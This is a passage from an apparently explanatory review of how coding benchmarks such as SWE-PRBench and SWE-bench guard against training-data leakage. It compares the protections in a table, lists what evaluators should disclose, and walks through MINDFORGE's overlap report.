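*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a benchmark for code review, combines several measures against leakage, including a penalty for popular repositories. Each repository is scored out of 100 for quality and needs 60 points to qualify, but having few stars earns at most 10 points, so a very popular project can still score 90. Kumar also used recent pull requests, extra GPL-licensed code and a similarity check, but accepts that some risk remains. He advises future evaluators to use only pull requests merged after each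 model's training cut-off, which would protect better than the star penalty.

### The protections compared

| Protection | Realism | Quality of tests | Size | Can outsiders repeat it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer code, renewed regularly | High | Usual errors, and more tests by AI | Often about 100 tasks per batch | Yes, with the same release | Until models train on newer data |
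| Leaving out known training data | High, but favours obscure projects | Unchanged | Can lose half the projects or more | Yes | As long as the model's data stays the same |
| Copyleft code | High, but for fewer kinds of project | Usual errors | Hundreds of tasks | Yes | Signs of memory within seven months |
| Private code | High | Outsiders can't tell | Limited by what owners will sell | No | Until a task leaks |
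| Functions without public tests | High | No developers' tests to compare with | Thousands of functions | Yes | Until someone publishes tests |
| Markers and passwords | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes | Until someone posts a clean copy |
| Renaming and rewriting | Lower, because names are artificial | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes, with the same seed | Probably longer, since names can change each time |
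| New tasks by engineers | High, but no maintainer has merged the solution | Can be better, though hidden assumptions remain | About 100 tasks | Only the public part | Longest for tasks kept private |

Of these methods, new tasks with a private portion best protect a public comparison of current models, but a hundred tasks are too few to distinguish models whose scores are a few points apart. Renaming is the most promising way to keep using the thousands of mined tasks, if larger tests on new issues confirm that it doesn't make the tasks harder.

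### What should a study disclose?

Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail, and that companies' internal benchmarks should meet the same standard. The trail would state:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which names and other details the tests require but the tasks don't mention;
- what the evaluators did to limit leakage;
- how much uncertainty remains;
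- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

The second score would be especially useful because it would show how much a known problem matters, but outsiders often can't calculate it. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published the findings of its audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can exclude exactly the tasks it found broken.

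A study should also name the benchmark release, each model's training cut-off, the agent and any limits on internet access. The choice of agent can matter as much as leakage. In the Center for AI Safety's runs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 50.7% of SWE-Bench Pro with Codex and 38.3% with a simpler agent that could only run commands.

Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) give a good example of an overlap report in *MINDFORGE*. They trained Qwen3.6-27B further on records of another model, GLM-5.2, writing programs from scratch, then compared the 562 repositories behind those programs with the benchmarks they used to test the further-trained model. Five repositories overlapped, affecting 17 tasks, and the paper lists each task's outcome before and after the extra training.

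Three of these tasks were from DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks, and the model failed all three both times. The other 14 were from SWE-bench Multilingual, and the model passed 11 of them before and 12 after. One more success out of 300 tasks adds a third of a point, but the model's score rose by about 5 points, so the overlap can't explain the improvement. The comparison also accounted for a project that had moved from `stedolan/jq` to `jqlang/jq`. Matching by name alone would have missed 9 of the 17 tasks.

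The overlap report covers only the extra training. The same projects may also be in the original training data of Qwen3.6-27B and in the training data of GLM-5.2, whose outputs Qwen3.6-27B learned from.
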